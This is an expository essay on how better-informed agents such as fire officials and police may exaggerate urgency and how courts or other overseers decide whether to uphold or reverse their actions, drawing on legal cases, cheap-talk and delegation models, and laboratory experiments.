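# How Informed Agents Exaggerate Urgency, and How Overseers Decide Whether to Uphold or Reverse

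## The agent, the overseer and the claim of urgency

People who face an emergency usually know more about it than the people who must approve what they do. A court that hears a house owner's complaint after a fire, for example, did not see what the fire chief saw. If the chief also gains from acting in cases where the court would not approve, he has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and the court has a reason to doubt him even when he is right.

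Economists and political scientists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here called the overseer) depends on another who knows more and wants something different. Baker and Kornhauser (2017), in *Delegation without Commitment*, date its formal study to Bengt Holmström's work of 1977 and 1984 and divide what followed into two strands. In delegation models, the overseer can commit in advance to upholding any decision within certain limits. In cheap-talk models, which derive from a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, the agent tries to influence her with messages that the agent can send freely and she cannot verify. Very little of this work is about urgency, so most of its results have to be applied by analogy, and they do not always fit well.

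### A house in San Francisco

On 24 December 1849 a fire spread through San Francisco, and John W. Geary, the alcalde (the town's chief magistrate), blew up a house and store belonging to Pascal Surocco and others. The owners were carrying out their goods at the time and could have saved more of them, perhaps all. They sued Geary for $65,000, and a trial court awarded them $7,500. The Supreme Court of California reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). The fire had reached the site within minutes and burned past it, so the house would have burned anyway. The owners could not recover the value of the goods either, because a rule that made officials wait while owners removed their goods would too often make the demolition useless.

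Geary was the agent. He had private information about how the fire looked and moved that night, which no judge could observe years later. He claimed that the house had to be destroyed. The judges were the overseer, and they had to uphold his action or reverse it, though they could not rebuild the house. When an act is irreversible, the overseer reverses it by making the agent pay for the loss and upholds it by excusing him from paying.

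Urgency is how much is lost if action is refused or delayed, and each party has a cutoff, a level of urgency above which that party wants the action. An owner's cutoff is high, and the judges remarked that his judgment is "clouded by interest, and the hope of saving his property". They did not apply this reasoning to the alcalde, whose position biases him in the opposite direction. An official who answers for the whole town and does not own the house may well destroy it on weaker grounds than someone who weighed both losses evenly. The agent's bias is how far his cutoff lies below the overseer's.

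An overseer can state her own cutoff for urgency. In *Harmony v. Mitchell* (1850), the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York required a danger "immediate and urgent, not contingent or remote" before an army could seize a trader's goods to keep them from the enemy. Even with that standard, the court still depends heavily on the man who was there to establish how urgent the case was.

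### Asking first and acting first

Geary acted without asking a judge. An agent can ask the overseer for permission and wait for it, or act first and leave her to decide afterwards whether the act stands. American police do both. They normally need a warrant, a judge's permission given in advance, to enter a home, but they may enter without one to help somebody in danger and defend the entry later. In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the United States Supreme Court restated the test for such an entry, which is whether the officers had "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that an occupant was seriously hurt or about to be.

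The order matters because refusing a request leaves things as they were, apart from the time lost, while undoing an act may cause further losses. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, compare a subordinate who needs prior approval with one whose superior can only stop the project once it is running, at a loss to herself. As an invented example, suppose stopping a project leaves her 5 worse off. She will then stop a project that leaves her 8 worse off than the one she would have picked, but accept one that leaves her only 3 worse off. An agent who acts first can therefore depart from her wishes in small ways without being stopped.

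In exchange, the agent risks being held liable if he is wrong. In the New Jersey case of *American Print Works v Lawrence* (1847), the court held that any citizen could destroy a building to stop a fire, but "at the peril of being held responsible for an error of judgment". A statute had given certain officers the power to judge whether the destruction was necessary and had made their judgment conclusive. The overseer had therefore handed the decision to those officers and could not review it.

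### Exaggeration and what resembles it

An agent exaggerates when he claims urgency but an overseer who knew what the agent knew at the time would not want the action upheld. A false alarm, a claim of urgency that no emergency follows, is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks.

In the Montana case, William Case's former girlfriend told police that he had threatened suicide over the telephone and that she had then heard a pop, followed by silence. Through the windows the officers saw an empty holster and a notepad. Nobody answered their knocking, and they went in thinking he might be bleeding. He was unhurt and hiding in a bedroom closet. When he threw back the closet curtain, holding what looked like a gun, an officer shot him. The judges unanimously upheld the entry because, on the facts the officers had at the time, it was reasonable to think he had shot himself or soon would. The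 officers were honestly mistaken about the wound, if they made a mistake at all. Geary's lawyers had made the same point about ships, arguing that a master who throws cargo overboard in a gale does not become liable if the gale then drops.

An overconfident agent also believes what he claims, but he gives too much weight to what only he can see. Baker and Kornhauser (2019), in *A Theory of Claim Resolution*, point out that the cheap-talk model leaves out errors of judgment, and they build a model that includes them. In each case, both parties see one fact and only the agent sees another. A "zealot" weighs the two facts as the principal does but wants to say yes more often, while an overconfident agent overweights his private fact. If we apply this model to urgency, the difference should show in an agent's record. The zealot's mistakes are all cases where he acts and shouldn't. The overconfident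 agent makes that mistake when his private impression is strong and the public facts are calm, but he also fails to act when the public facts are alarming and his own impression is not. An overseer who sees both kinds of mistake should suspect the agent's judgment before his motives.

Some agents raise alarms on slight evidence and say so openly. If missing an emergency does ten times as much harm as a needless response, the agent should raise an alarm whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds one in eleven, and an honest agent who does so will be wrong about ten of every eleven of his weakest alarms. The overseer may want this policy. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case*, cites an earlier ruling that officers "do not need ironclad proof" of a serious injury before they enter. An open threshold deceives nobody, since the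 overseer knows how little each alarm means. To tell such an agent from an exaggerator, she needs to know what he told her an alarm would mean as well as how many of his alarms were false.

### Why urgency differs from other private information

Most private information stays useful long enough for someone else to check it. The seller of a used car knows its faults, but the buyer can have a mechanic inspect it before deciding. In an emergency, an overseer can also check what the agent knows, but the delay does harm.

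Aghion and Tirole work out this trade-off for a superior who receives a proposal she cannot judge. The product will be obsolete in T days, and each day she spends investigating is a day's profit gone. If she approves blind, the project earns on average a fraction α of what her own best choice would earn. If she investigates, she has at first a chance h per day of learning which choice is best. One more day of checking therefore costs her α of a day's profit, and it brings a chance h of gaining the missing 1 − α on every day that remains. Leaving interest aside, she approves without any check when

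α / (1 − α) ≥ h × T.

When α is 0.6 and h is 0.1, the left side is 1.5, so she approves anything with fifteen days or fewer left.

In that model both parties know T, but suppose that only the agent does. He then has a reason to say it is short, because the shorter she believes it to be, the less she checks. A claim of urgency is therefore a reason to take the action and also a reason to skip the inquiry that might expose it. For example, someone who reports that a bridge is badly built gives a reason to inspect it, but adding that it will fall within the hour gives a reason not to.

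An agent can also manufacture urgency. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modelling it, that an agent whose project would not suit his superior might hold it back until she has little time to look into it, and that she might then treat lateness as a warning sign. The agent's own delay is one of the few things about urgency that an overseer can measure afterwards. The Montana officers went in about 40 minutes after they arrived. They had used the time to knock, look through the windows and wait for their chief, and what they saw and heard became part of the case for going in, though a suspicious reader could take the delay as proof that waiting was tolerable.

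A demolition that stops a fire can also remove the evidence that it was needed. Surocco lost because the fire burned past his house, which proved that the house was doomed, but also that the explosion had not stopped the fire there. Had it worked, Surocco could have argued that the fire was dying anyway, and Geary would have had no burnt ground to point to. Some of the demolitions that night probably did work. York and Keefe, in a short account of the fire, credit its end to the blowing up and pulling down of buildings along its edge. In *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), the California Supreme Court considered another house that the alcalde had ordered destroyed in the same fire. Referees found that the fire would not inevitably have taken it, which could mean either that the demolition was needless or that the demolitions kept the fire away. The judges did not decide which, because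 they ruled that the alcalde and the town council had no legal authority to destroy the building and that the town therefore owed nothing for it.

Refused claims are easier to check. If the overseer refuses and the emergency was real, everyone can see the loss. She therefore tends to get her clearest evidence of an agent's honesty from cases where she wrongly doubted him.

### Bayes' rule and equilibrium

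An overseer who cannot check the facts can still use Bayes' rule to weigh a claim of urgency by considering when the agent makes such claims. Suppose that 20 of every 100 cases are real emergencies, and that the agent claims urgency in all 20 of them and in 20 of the other 80. She hears 40 claims, and half are true, so a claim raises her belief in an emergency from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. If he claimed urgency in all 100 cases, a claim would leave her belief at 20 per cent, and if he did so only in emergencies, it would raise it to 100 per cent.

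How often he exaggerates, though, depends on how she responds. Suppose she upholds whenever an emergency is at least as likely as not, he wants action in every case, and claiming urgency has no downside for him. If he exaggerates in only a quarter of the quiet cases, a claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, so she upholds every one. He then has no reason to stop at a quarter, and he claims urgency in the other 60 quiet cases too. Her belief on hearing a claim drops to 20 per cent, and she stops upholding.

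In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each party's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and the overseer's beliefs follow from the agent's actual strategy by Bayes' rule. Baker and Kornhauser use this concept to model an agent who resolves a claim and a principal who then affirms or reverses. The concept requires that the overseer know how the agent behaves across cases, even though she does not know the facts of the case in front of her. The agent can therefore leave her uncertain but cannot fool her on average. Such knowledge is more plausible for a court that has reviewed hundreds of police entries than for a town in its first great fire.

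### The running example

We will compare the models using one numerical example. Urgency is a number u between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent observes u, but the overseer knows only its distribution. If she upholds, she gets u − 0.6 and the agent gets u − (0.6 − b), where b is his bias. If she reverses, both get 0. She therefore prefers to uphold when u is above a cutoff of 0.6, while his cutoff is 0.6 − b. Both know b, which is 0.2 here, so his cutoff is 0.4.

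| Urgency | Worth of upholding to the overseer | Worth of upholding to the agent (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The agent and the overseer usually want the same thing. At 0.3 neither wants the action, and at 0.8 both do. They disagree only between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of all cases, where he wants the action and she doesn't. A claim of urgency in that range is an exaggeration.

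Without a report from the agent, the overseer knows only that urgency averages 0.5. Upholding would lose her 0.1 on average, so she reverses every time and gets 0. If she could see the urgency u herself, she would uphold whenever it was above 0.6. That happens in 40 per cent of cases and gains her an average of 0.2 in those cases, or 0.08 across all cases. The agent's information is therefore worth at most 0.08 per case to her.

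The set-up is deliberately simple. The agent sees urgency exactly, so he cannot be honestly mistaken or overconfident. His claim has no direct effect on his payoff, and he and the overseer interact only once. She cannot check his claim or commit to a rule beforehand. Reversal returns both payoffs to 0, which fits a refused request much better than an act that cannot be undone, such as the demolition of Surocco's store.

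## What an unverified claim can tell the overseer

The running example is a cheap-talk model, in which the agent's claims are free and the overseer cannot check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates such models from models of verifiable disclosure, in which an agent may withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A cheap-talk claim still carries some information if the agent would rather not have the action in some cases, because the overseer can rule those cases out when she hears the claim. Whether that is enough to change her decision depends on the agent's bias.

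### Solving the running example

Suppose the overseer upholds every claim of urgency and reverses when the agent makes none. The agent then does best by claiming urgency whenever he wants the action, which is when u is above 0.6 − b. A claim tells her only that u lies somewhere between 0.6 − b and 1. Every value in that range is equally likely, so the average is

(0.6 − b + 1) / 2 = 0.8 − b/2.

She is right to uphold if this average is at least 0.6, which holds when b is 0.4 or less. If he makes no claim, urgency is below her cutoff, so she is right to reverse. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

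| Bias b | Agent claims urgency above | Share of claims that are exaggerations | Average urgency behind a claim | Overseer's gain per case if she upholds every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | none | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 in 3 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 in 7 | 0.65 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 in 2 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 in 9 | 0.55 | −0.045 |

At a bias of 0.3, the overseer upholds every claim, although 3 in 7 are exaggerations. True claims raise her payoff by 0.08 per case and exaggerations lower it by 0.045, a net gain of 0.035. She knows what share of claims are exaggerated but not which ones, so she cannot reject only those.

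At a bias of 0.5, the overseer would lose by upholding, so she refuses everything, as she would if the agent had said nothing. She refuses even actions that both parties want, because an agent who sees 0.95 can't say anything that an agent who sees 0.15 wouldn't also say. The overseer therefore tolerates exaggeration up to a limit, beyond which she rejects the agent's true claims along with his false ones.

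An agent whose bias exceeds the limit would gain if he could commit to claiming urgency less often. With a bias of 0.5, he gets nothing. If he could bind himself to claim urgency only above 0.2, the average urgency behind his claims would be 0.6, the overseer would uphold them, and he would get 0.40 per case. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, prove a general version of this for a model of project approval. If he could commit, an agent whose bias is too large would choose to behave as if it were exactly at the limit, while an agent within the limit would not restrain himself. Without a way to commit, an agent with a bias of 0.5 who sees an urgency of 0.15 still wants the action, and nothing stops him from claiming urgency to get it.

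The limit also depends on the overseer's cutoff. If her cutoff is c instead of 0.6, the same calculation gives a largest tolerable bias of 1 − c, as long as c is above 0.5. An overseer with a cutoff of 0.8 will listen only to an agent whose bias is 0.2 or less. By this reasoning, an overseer applying a strict standard, such as the "immediate and urgent" danger of *Harmony v. Mitchell*, can rely less on an officer's unsupported word than one applying a lenient standard.

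If the overseer's cutoff is below 0.5, she would uphold without hearing anything, so she can learn from the agent only that a case is not urgent. Suppose that her cutoff is 0.4 and his is 0.1. He admits that there is no urgency only when u is below 0.1, and she can believe him because he wants the action more often than she does. Similarly, in Garfagnini and colleagues' model, a principal who would accept a project without advice can always rely on a biased agent's recommendation to reject it.

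Their model also drops the running example's assumption that the agent knows exactly how urgent the case is. Their agent sees only imperfect evidence of whether a project is good or bad, so some of his false claims are honest mistakes. Both parties lose the same amount from a bad project, but he gains more than she does from a good one. Suppose that one project in three is good, and that she gains as much from a good project as she loses from a bad one. With the simplest form of evidence they consider, she follows his recommendation as long as he gains no more than four times as much as she does from a good project. An overseer can therefore rely on a fallible and quite biased agent if she knows how biased he is.

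The agent gains nothing from a richer vocabulary when the overseer can only uphold or reverse. If she upheld cases that he called "desperate" and reversed those he called "serious", he would say "desperate" whenever he wanted the action. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, prove that with two possible actions, every equilibrium has the same outcome as one that uses at most two messages. They also show that a claim can affect the decision only if there is at least one case in which both parties want the action and one in which neither does. In the running example, this condition fails once b reaches 0.6, because the agent then wants the action every time. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the condition holds, but the cases of disagreement outweigh the cases of agreement, so the overseer still reverses.

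### When the overseer can choose how much to do

Many emergencies allow a response of any size. A fire department can send one engine or ten, and a mayor can clear one street or a whole district. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied this kind of decision in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the standard example of their model, urgency u is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the overseer picks a response a. She loses (a − u)², so she wants a response equal to the urgency. The agent loses (a − u − b)², so he wants a response larger than the urgency by b.

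Exact reporting cannot be an equilibrium here. If the overseer could work out urgency precisely from the agent's reports, an agent with a bias of 0.1 who saw 0.5 would send the report that belongs to 0.6 and get the response he prefers. Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium instead divides the range of urgency into intervals, and that the agent in effect reports only which interval the case falls in. These vaguer reports discourage exaggeration because overstating urgency now means claiming a higher interval, which brings a much larger response than he wants.

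The boundaries between intervals follow from an indifference condition. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from w to x and the next from x to y. The overseer answers each report with the midpoint of its interval, (w + x)/2 or (x + y)/2. An agent who sees exactly x must find the two responses equally good, so his preferred response, x + b, must lie halfway between them:

x + b = ½ × [(w + x)/2 + (x + y)/2].

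Rearranging gives

y − x = (x − w) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, so reports of low urgency can be fairly precise while those of high urgency are vague. Because the intervals keep growing and must fit between 0 and 1, there can be N of them only if 2b × N × (N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.02 allows at most five intervals. With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one interval fits, and the agent's report is useless.

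With a bias of 0.1, two intervals fit. The second must be 0.4 longer than the first, so the boundary is at 0.3. The overseer responds with 0.15 to a report of low urgency and 0.65 to a report of high urgency. An agent who sees 0.25 wants a response of 0.35, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully reports low urgency. An agent who sees 0.35 wants 0.45, which is nearer to 0.65, so he reports high urgency. An agent who sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so he is indifferent between the reports.

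The agent does not mislead the overseer on average in this equilibrium, because she allows for his bias. She responds with 0.15 in 30 per cent of cases and with 0.65 in the other 70 per cent, so her average response is 0.5, the same as average urgency. She still loses information, because she treats a case with urgency 0.35 the same as one with urgency 0.95. Her average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she heard nothing and zero if she knew the true urgency.

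This hurts the agent too. His average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if he could report the truth and have her act on it. His bias gets him no larger response on average and leaves both of them with responses that fit the cases badly. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both parties would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the agent learned anything.

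### Why two-way decisions favour a biased agent

The agent in the running example does much better because of his bias. At b = 0.2, the overseer upholds in 60 per cent of cases, compared with the 40 per cent she would uphold if she could see urgency herself. Her beliefs are correct on average here as well. She expects urgency of 0.7 after a claim and 0.2 after silence and, weighted by how often each occurs, these average 0.5. The agent therefore gets more favourable decisions without deceiving her about how urgent cases are on average.

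Garfagnini and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of responses available. An overseer who can choose any response chooses a weaker one when she expects exaggeration. If she can only uphold or reverse, she cannot make that adjustment and must either accept the exaggerated claims along with the true ones or reject both. She prefers to accept both while the bias is small.

The agent is also tempted to exaggerate in fewer cases when the overseer can only uphold or reverse. An agent who sees urgency of 0.8 gets the decision he wants by reporting it plainly, so he has no reason to make the case sound worse. Overstating can help him only at levels of urgency where he and the overseer disagree about the decision. If the overseer could vary the size of the response, the agent would want a slightly larger one at almost every level, and an equilibrium would have to remove the temptation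 at each.

More choice can therefore leave the overseer with less information, but not necessarily worse off. Using the losses from Crawford and Sobel's example and a bias of 0.3, suppose first that the overseer can respond only with 0 or 1. Her cutoff is 0.5 and the agent's is 0.2. She follows his claims, and her average loss is 0.173. If she can instead choose any response between 0 and 1, his report becomes useless because the bias is above 0.25, so she ignores it and always responds with 0.5. But her loss falls to 0.083, because a middling response is never very wrong. Similarly, a mayor who can order a partial evacuation may have less use for the fire chief's opinion and still make better decisions.

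When there are several possible responses, no general rule is as simple as the limit of 0.4. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that for decisions with many possible states and actions, it is NP-hard to determine whether the receiver of a message can gain anything from it, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. For decisions with only two actions, the paper gives a fast way to compute the sender's best equilibrium.

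Garfagnini and colleagues also study an overseer who has some evidence of her own, such as a judge who can read a dispatcher's log. Whatever the agent claims, she refuses if her evidence is weak enough and upholds if it is strong enough. She follows his claim only when her evidence falls in between. A more biased agent claims urgency more freely, and she demands stronger evidence of her own before she goes along. When each party's evidence can be arbitrarily strong, his claims remain somewhat useful however biased he is. She gradually gives them less weight as his bias grows, whereas the overseer in the running example stops listening all at once.

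In this setting, degrees of urgency can again inform the overseer. A stronger claim persuades her even when her own evidence for the action is weaker. An agent with only moderate evidence may not want to persuade her in that case, because the action would probably be a mistake that hurts him too. He then has a reason to say "serious" and save "desperate" for cases where he is sure.

### When the overseer ignores everything

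All these models also have a babbling equilibrium, in which the agent's claims carry no information. If the overseer ignores whatever the agent says, the agent has no reason to claim urgency more often in urgent cases than in others. And if the agent does not claim it more often in urgent cases, the overseer is right to ignore the claims. This equilibrium exists even if the agent has no bias.

In the running example, babbling means that the overseer reverses every case and both parties get 0, although at b = 0.2 she could have had 0.06. Garfagnini and colleagues set this equilibrium aside as "not particularly natural", and most applied work does the same. Kamada and Siththaranjan give some support for this when there are two actions. They show that no equilibrium is worse for the overseer than babbling and that the two parties never rank equilibria in opposite ways, so neither would object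 to moving to a better one. But the theory does not explain how they would get there. If an official has stopped reading a department's urgent memos, the department has no reason to write them carefully, and a single careful memo will not change her habit because she will not read it.

### Credulous overseers, and overseers who do not know the bias

So far the overseer has known how the agent behaves. A credulous overseer instead takes the agent's claims at face value. In the running example, when she hears a claim, she believes that urgency is above 0.6, the level above which she would want the action.

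Up to a bias of 0.4, credulity does not reduce the overseer's payoff, because she upholds every claim and so does an overseer who understands the agent perfectly. At b = 0.2, the credulous overseer thinks that urgency averages 0.8 behind a claim when it really averages 0.7, but both figures are above her cutoff, so her decision is the same. At b = 0.5, the sceptical overseer refuses everything and gets 0, while the credulous one still upholds every claim and loses 0.045 per case. The agent does not need to know which overseer he faces. He can make claims without penalty, so he makes one whenever he wants the action and hopes the overseer is credulous.

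When responses can vary, an overseer can do better by believing the agent. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and she acts on whatever figure he reports. He adds 0.1 to the truth, up to a maximum of 1, and she responds slightly too strongly each time. Her average loss is about 0.009, less than a third of the 0.031 she loses in equilibrium, because a small, predictable overreaction does her less harm than vague reports. In effect she has handed him the decision, an arrangement that a later section examines. At a bias of 0.4, however, she loses about 0.117 by believing him and only 0.083 by ignoring him.

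An overseer may also know that agents exaggerate without knowing how much a particular agent does. Suppose that some agents have no bias and the rest have a bias of 0.5, and she cannot tell them apart. Upholding gains her 0.08 per case with the first group and loses her 0.045 with the second, so she upholds everyone's claims if at least 36 per cent of agents are unbiased. The biased agents then benefit from being mixed in with the unbiased ones, because she would refuse their claims if she could recognise them. If fewer than 36 per cent are unbiased, she refuses everyone's claims, including those of unbiased agents that she would gain from upholding.

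Uncertainty about the agent's bias can also be enough to make the overseer stop accepting his claims. Her gain from upholding every claim is 0.08 − b²/2, which falls faster as the bias grows. If she knew his bias was 0.35, she would accept his claims and gain about 0.019 per case. If his bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6, the average is still 0.35, but she would lose about 0.013 per case by upholding his claims, so she refuses. An agent with a moderate bias may therefore benefit from revealing it, but just saying so won't help much if an agent with a bias of 0.6 could say the same.

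### Do people behave like this?

Field data rarely show what an agent privately knew or how far his interests differed from the overseer's, so economists have tested cheap talk mostly in laboratories. Cai and Wang ran one of the best-known tests in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006). Their subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in pairs over computers. In each round, the agent saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the overseer a message about it. The overseer then picked a response from 1 to 9. The overseer earned most if her response matched the number, while the agent earned most if it was higher than the number by a known amount, d. No two subjects were paired twice, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

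In theory, messages can be fully honest when d is 0.5 but can convey no information when d is 4. The table compares these predictions with what the students did in the three main sessions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the message or response followed the secret number perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it was unrelated to the number.

| d | What the agent can convey in theory | Correlation of number and message: predicted / actual | Correlation of number and response: predicted / actual | Overseer's average points: predicted / actual |
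|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the exact number | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | whether it is above 3 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | whether it is above 1 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | nothing | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

As Crawford and Sobel's theory implies, agents revealed less as their interests moved away from the overseers'. But they revealed more than the theory allows, except when d was 0.5. Cai and Wang call this excess overcommunication.

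In the rounds with d = 4, agents sent the message 9 in 332 of 580 rounds, but their messages still depended on the number they saw. Those who saw a 1 most often reported a 5, the response they wanted. Overseers could have used this pattern. When they heard a 5, the true number averaged 3.25, but they responded with 4.3 on average. When they heard a 9, it averaged just under 6, and they responded with 6.6 on average. They trusted the messages so much that they earned less than they could have expected from ignoring them and always choosing 5.

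These figures contradict the claim that the agent fools nobody on average. Groseclose (2021), in *Do humans rationally discount biased signals?*, reanalyzed the same data to examine this point, which he says Cai and Wang largely ignored. The overseers discounted what they heard, but by too little, and their responses leaned in the direction agents wanted in every version of the experiment. He puts the result at about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how far an agent can fool an overseer.

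Cai and Wang tested two simple explanations for the extra trust. One was that overseers defer to anyone who seems to be an expert, so in one session the agents received a random number in a tenth of rounds, but overcommunication hardly changed. The other was that students need practice, so 32 of them played 31 rounds with d fixed at 4. The overseers averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six, with no sign that experience made them more sceptical.

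Cai and Wang's most developed explanation is that people reason to different depths. Some agents tell the truth. Others name the response they want because they expect the overseer to believe them, and others exaggerate further because they expect her to discount what they say. Overseers differ in the same way, and some believe every claim. About three quarters of the students fitted one of these types. Cai and Wang also tested a model in which players understand each other but make random mistakes. It matched the pattern of communication fairly well, so it is unclear from the data how much of the honesty comes from naive agents.

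Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, ran a similar game with 118 students in Taiwan. The secret number ran from 1 to 5, and the agent wanted a response that was 0, 1 or 2 higher than the number. When the difference was 0, honesty and trust were almost complete. When it was 2 and theory predicted no communication, the correlation between number and message was still 0.39. The same students then played a game with only three numbers, and where theory again predicted no communication, the correlation was 0.24. Hsieh and Wang classify 47 per cent of agents in the five-number game, and 63 per cent in the three-number game, as the kind who exaggerate further to offset the overseer's discount.

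This matters for urgency because deciding whether to uphold or reverse is simpler than either game. If people exaggerate more skilfully when the choice is simple, overseers who make two-way decisions should expect less unforced honesty than Cai and Wang found. The evidence is thin, though. The simpler game always came second, so practice may have contributed, although Hsieh and Wang found little change between the first and second halves of either game. They also cite a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy with only two states, two messages and two actions. Its agents lied more often when lying paid them more or cost the other person less. This suggests some people dislike harming others by lying, which the cheap-talk model doesn't account for.

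*Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* reports two findings that have held up across 25 years of such experiments. People reveal less as interests diverge, but they do not sort cases into the intervals that Crawford and Sobel derived. Instead, agents tend to add something to the true number, which overseers could subtract. The paper examines whether this is related to using numbers as messages. If an agent adds 4 to every number, an overseer can learn to subtract it, but there is no obvious way to make the same correction to a claim like "the whole block will go".

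## Upholding or reversing an action already taken

An overseer who reviews an action usually has evidence besides the agent's word, such as a call log or photographs of the site, even if she cannot recover everything the agent saw and heard. The agent usually dislikes being reversed. Baker and Kornhauser include both features in their model of review in *Delegation without Commitment*. Their examples are trial judges under an appeal court and officials who decide asylum or insurance claims. None of these is an emergency, so applying the model to urgency goes beyond their examples.

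### What the overseer can see for herself

Every case in the model has two independent facts, x and y, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The overseer and the agent both see x, but only the agent sees y. In a contract dispute, x might be the text of the contract and y how believable the main witness was. In an emergency, x might be the visible signs, such as smoke or an empty holster, and y what only the person on the spot could perceive.

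The agent looks at both facts and decides whether to act. The overseer sees x and the agent's decision, then upholds or reverses it. If she reverses it, the opposite of his decision takes effect.

She wants action when x + y is more than 1, so when the visible signs are weak, the private evidence must be strong. When x is 0.1, for example, she wants action only if y is above 0.9. If the final decision is not the one she wants, her loss is the distance between y and her cutoff of 1 − x.

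The overseer does not know which kind of agent she has. With probability µ he is conscientious and decides as she would if she could see y. Otherwise he is biased and wants action whenever y is above 0.5, whatever the visible signs. The biased agent's loss from a wrong outcome is the distance between y and 0.5. Each reversal adds a loss of k, which Baker and Kornhauser interpret as harm to his reputation or self-respect.

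This agent is overconfident in the sense described earlier, so he wants action too often when the visible signs are weak and too rarely when they are strong. The agent in the running example, by contrast, always wants action more often than the overseer does.

### When she defers

When x is 0.5, the overseer and the biased agent want the same thing, so she upholds whatever he does. As the visible signs weaken, her cutoff for y rises above his and the disagreement grows. Suppose that x is below 0.5, that the agent has acted, and that a biased agent acts whenever he wants to. Upholding is then a mistake if he is biased and y lies between 0.5 and 1 − x. Reversing is a mistake if y is above 1 − x, when either kind of agent would have been right to act. Leaving out the probability that he acts, which divides both sides equally, she compares

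(1 − µ) × (0.5 − x)² / 2 for upholding with x² / 2 for reversing.

If µ is 0.5, upholding is the less harmful mistake whenever x is above about 0.21. The same calculation for strong visible signs, with inaction as the doubtful decision, gives an upper limit of about 0.79. Between these limits the overseer upholds everything, including decisions she would think wrong if she went by the visible facts alone. At x = 0.3, for instance, an action has a 30 per cent chance of being right before she considers who took it, and a 75 per cent chance once she allows for the agent's private knowledge.

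Outside these limits, the overseer still upholds every routine decision, meaning one that fits the visible facts. If there are few signs of an emergency and the agent does nothing, even a biased agent must have seen little to worry him, because in such cases he is more willing to act than she is. She becomes suspicious only when a decision is surprising, such as drastic action when everything looked calm.

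The overseer cannot handle surprising decisions with a simple rule. Suppose there are 100 cases in which x is 0.1, half with conscientious agents and half with biased ones. If she upheld every action, the conscientious agents would act in 5 cases and the biased agents in 25, and 20 of the biased agents' actions would be wrong. She would do better to reverse every action. But then, to avoid losing k, biased agents would stop acting. Only conscientious agents would still act, and she would want to uphold their actions.

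In equilibrium she reverses some surprising actions, and biased agents hold back part of the way. The biased agent's cutoff, ŷ, has to make upholding and reversing equally costly to her, which gives

√(1 − µ) × (1 − x − ŷ) = x.

At x = 0.1 his cutoff is about 0.76, so he ends up between the 0.5 he wants and the 0.9 she wants. Her probability of reversing, r, has to leave him indifferent at exactly that point. Doing nothing costs him ŷ − 0.5, while acting costs him r × (ŷ − 0.5 + k) on average, so

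r = (ŷ − 0.5) / (ŷ − 0.5 + k).

When k is 0.1, the overseer reverses about 72 per cent of surprising actions. (Here r is always the probability of reversing, whereas Baker and Kornhauser use their symbol sometimes for the probability of reversing and sometimes for that of upholding.) The table uses the same values of µ and k.

| Visible signs x | Overseer wants action if y is above | Biased agent acts if y is above | Share of actions she reverses |
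|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 79% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 72% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 15% |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

This restraint hurts conscientious agents when a real emergency looks calm from outside. An agent who acts at x = 0.1 because y is 0.95 is right, but the overseer reverses him 72 per cent of the time. In 100 cases where x = 0.1, agents of both kinds act about 17 times and are right about 10 times. The overseer still wouldn't gain by upholding more often, because the wrong actions are wrong by a larger margin than the right ones are right.

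The probability matters only because the agent cannot predict what the judge will do, not because she decides at random. Baker and Kornhauser therefore call the bounds on his discretion "blurred."

A larger reversal loss, k, does not make the biased agent more careful, because his cutoff depends only on x and µ. If k were 0.5 instead of 0.1, he would still act at x = 0.1 whenever y was above 0.76, but the overseer would need to reverse only 34 per cent of actions to keep him at that cutoff. As the agent's reputation improves, the range of x in which she upholds every action widens only slowly. If µ is 0.9, the range runs from about 0.12 to 0.88. If she knows he is biased, it still runs from 0.25 to 0.75, which is half of all cases, because his bias does little harm when the visible facts are inconclusive.

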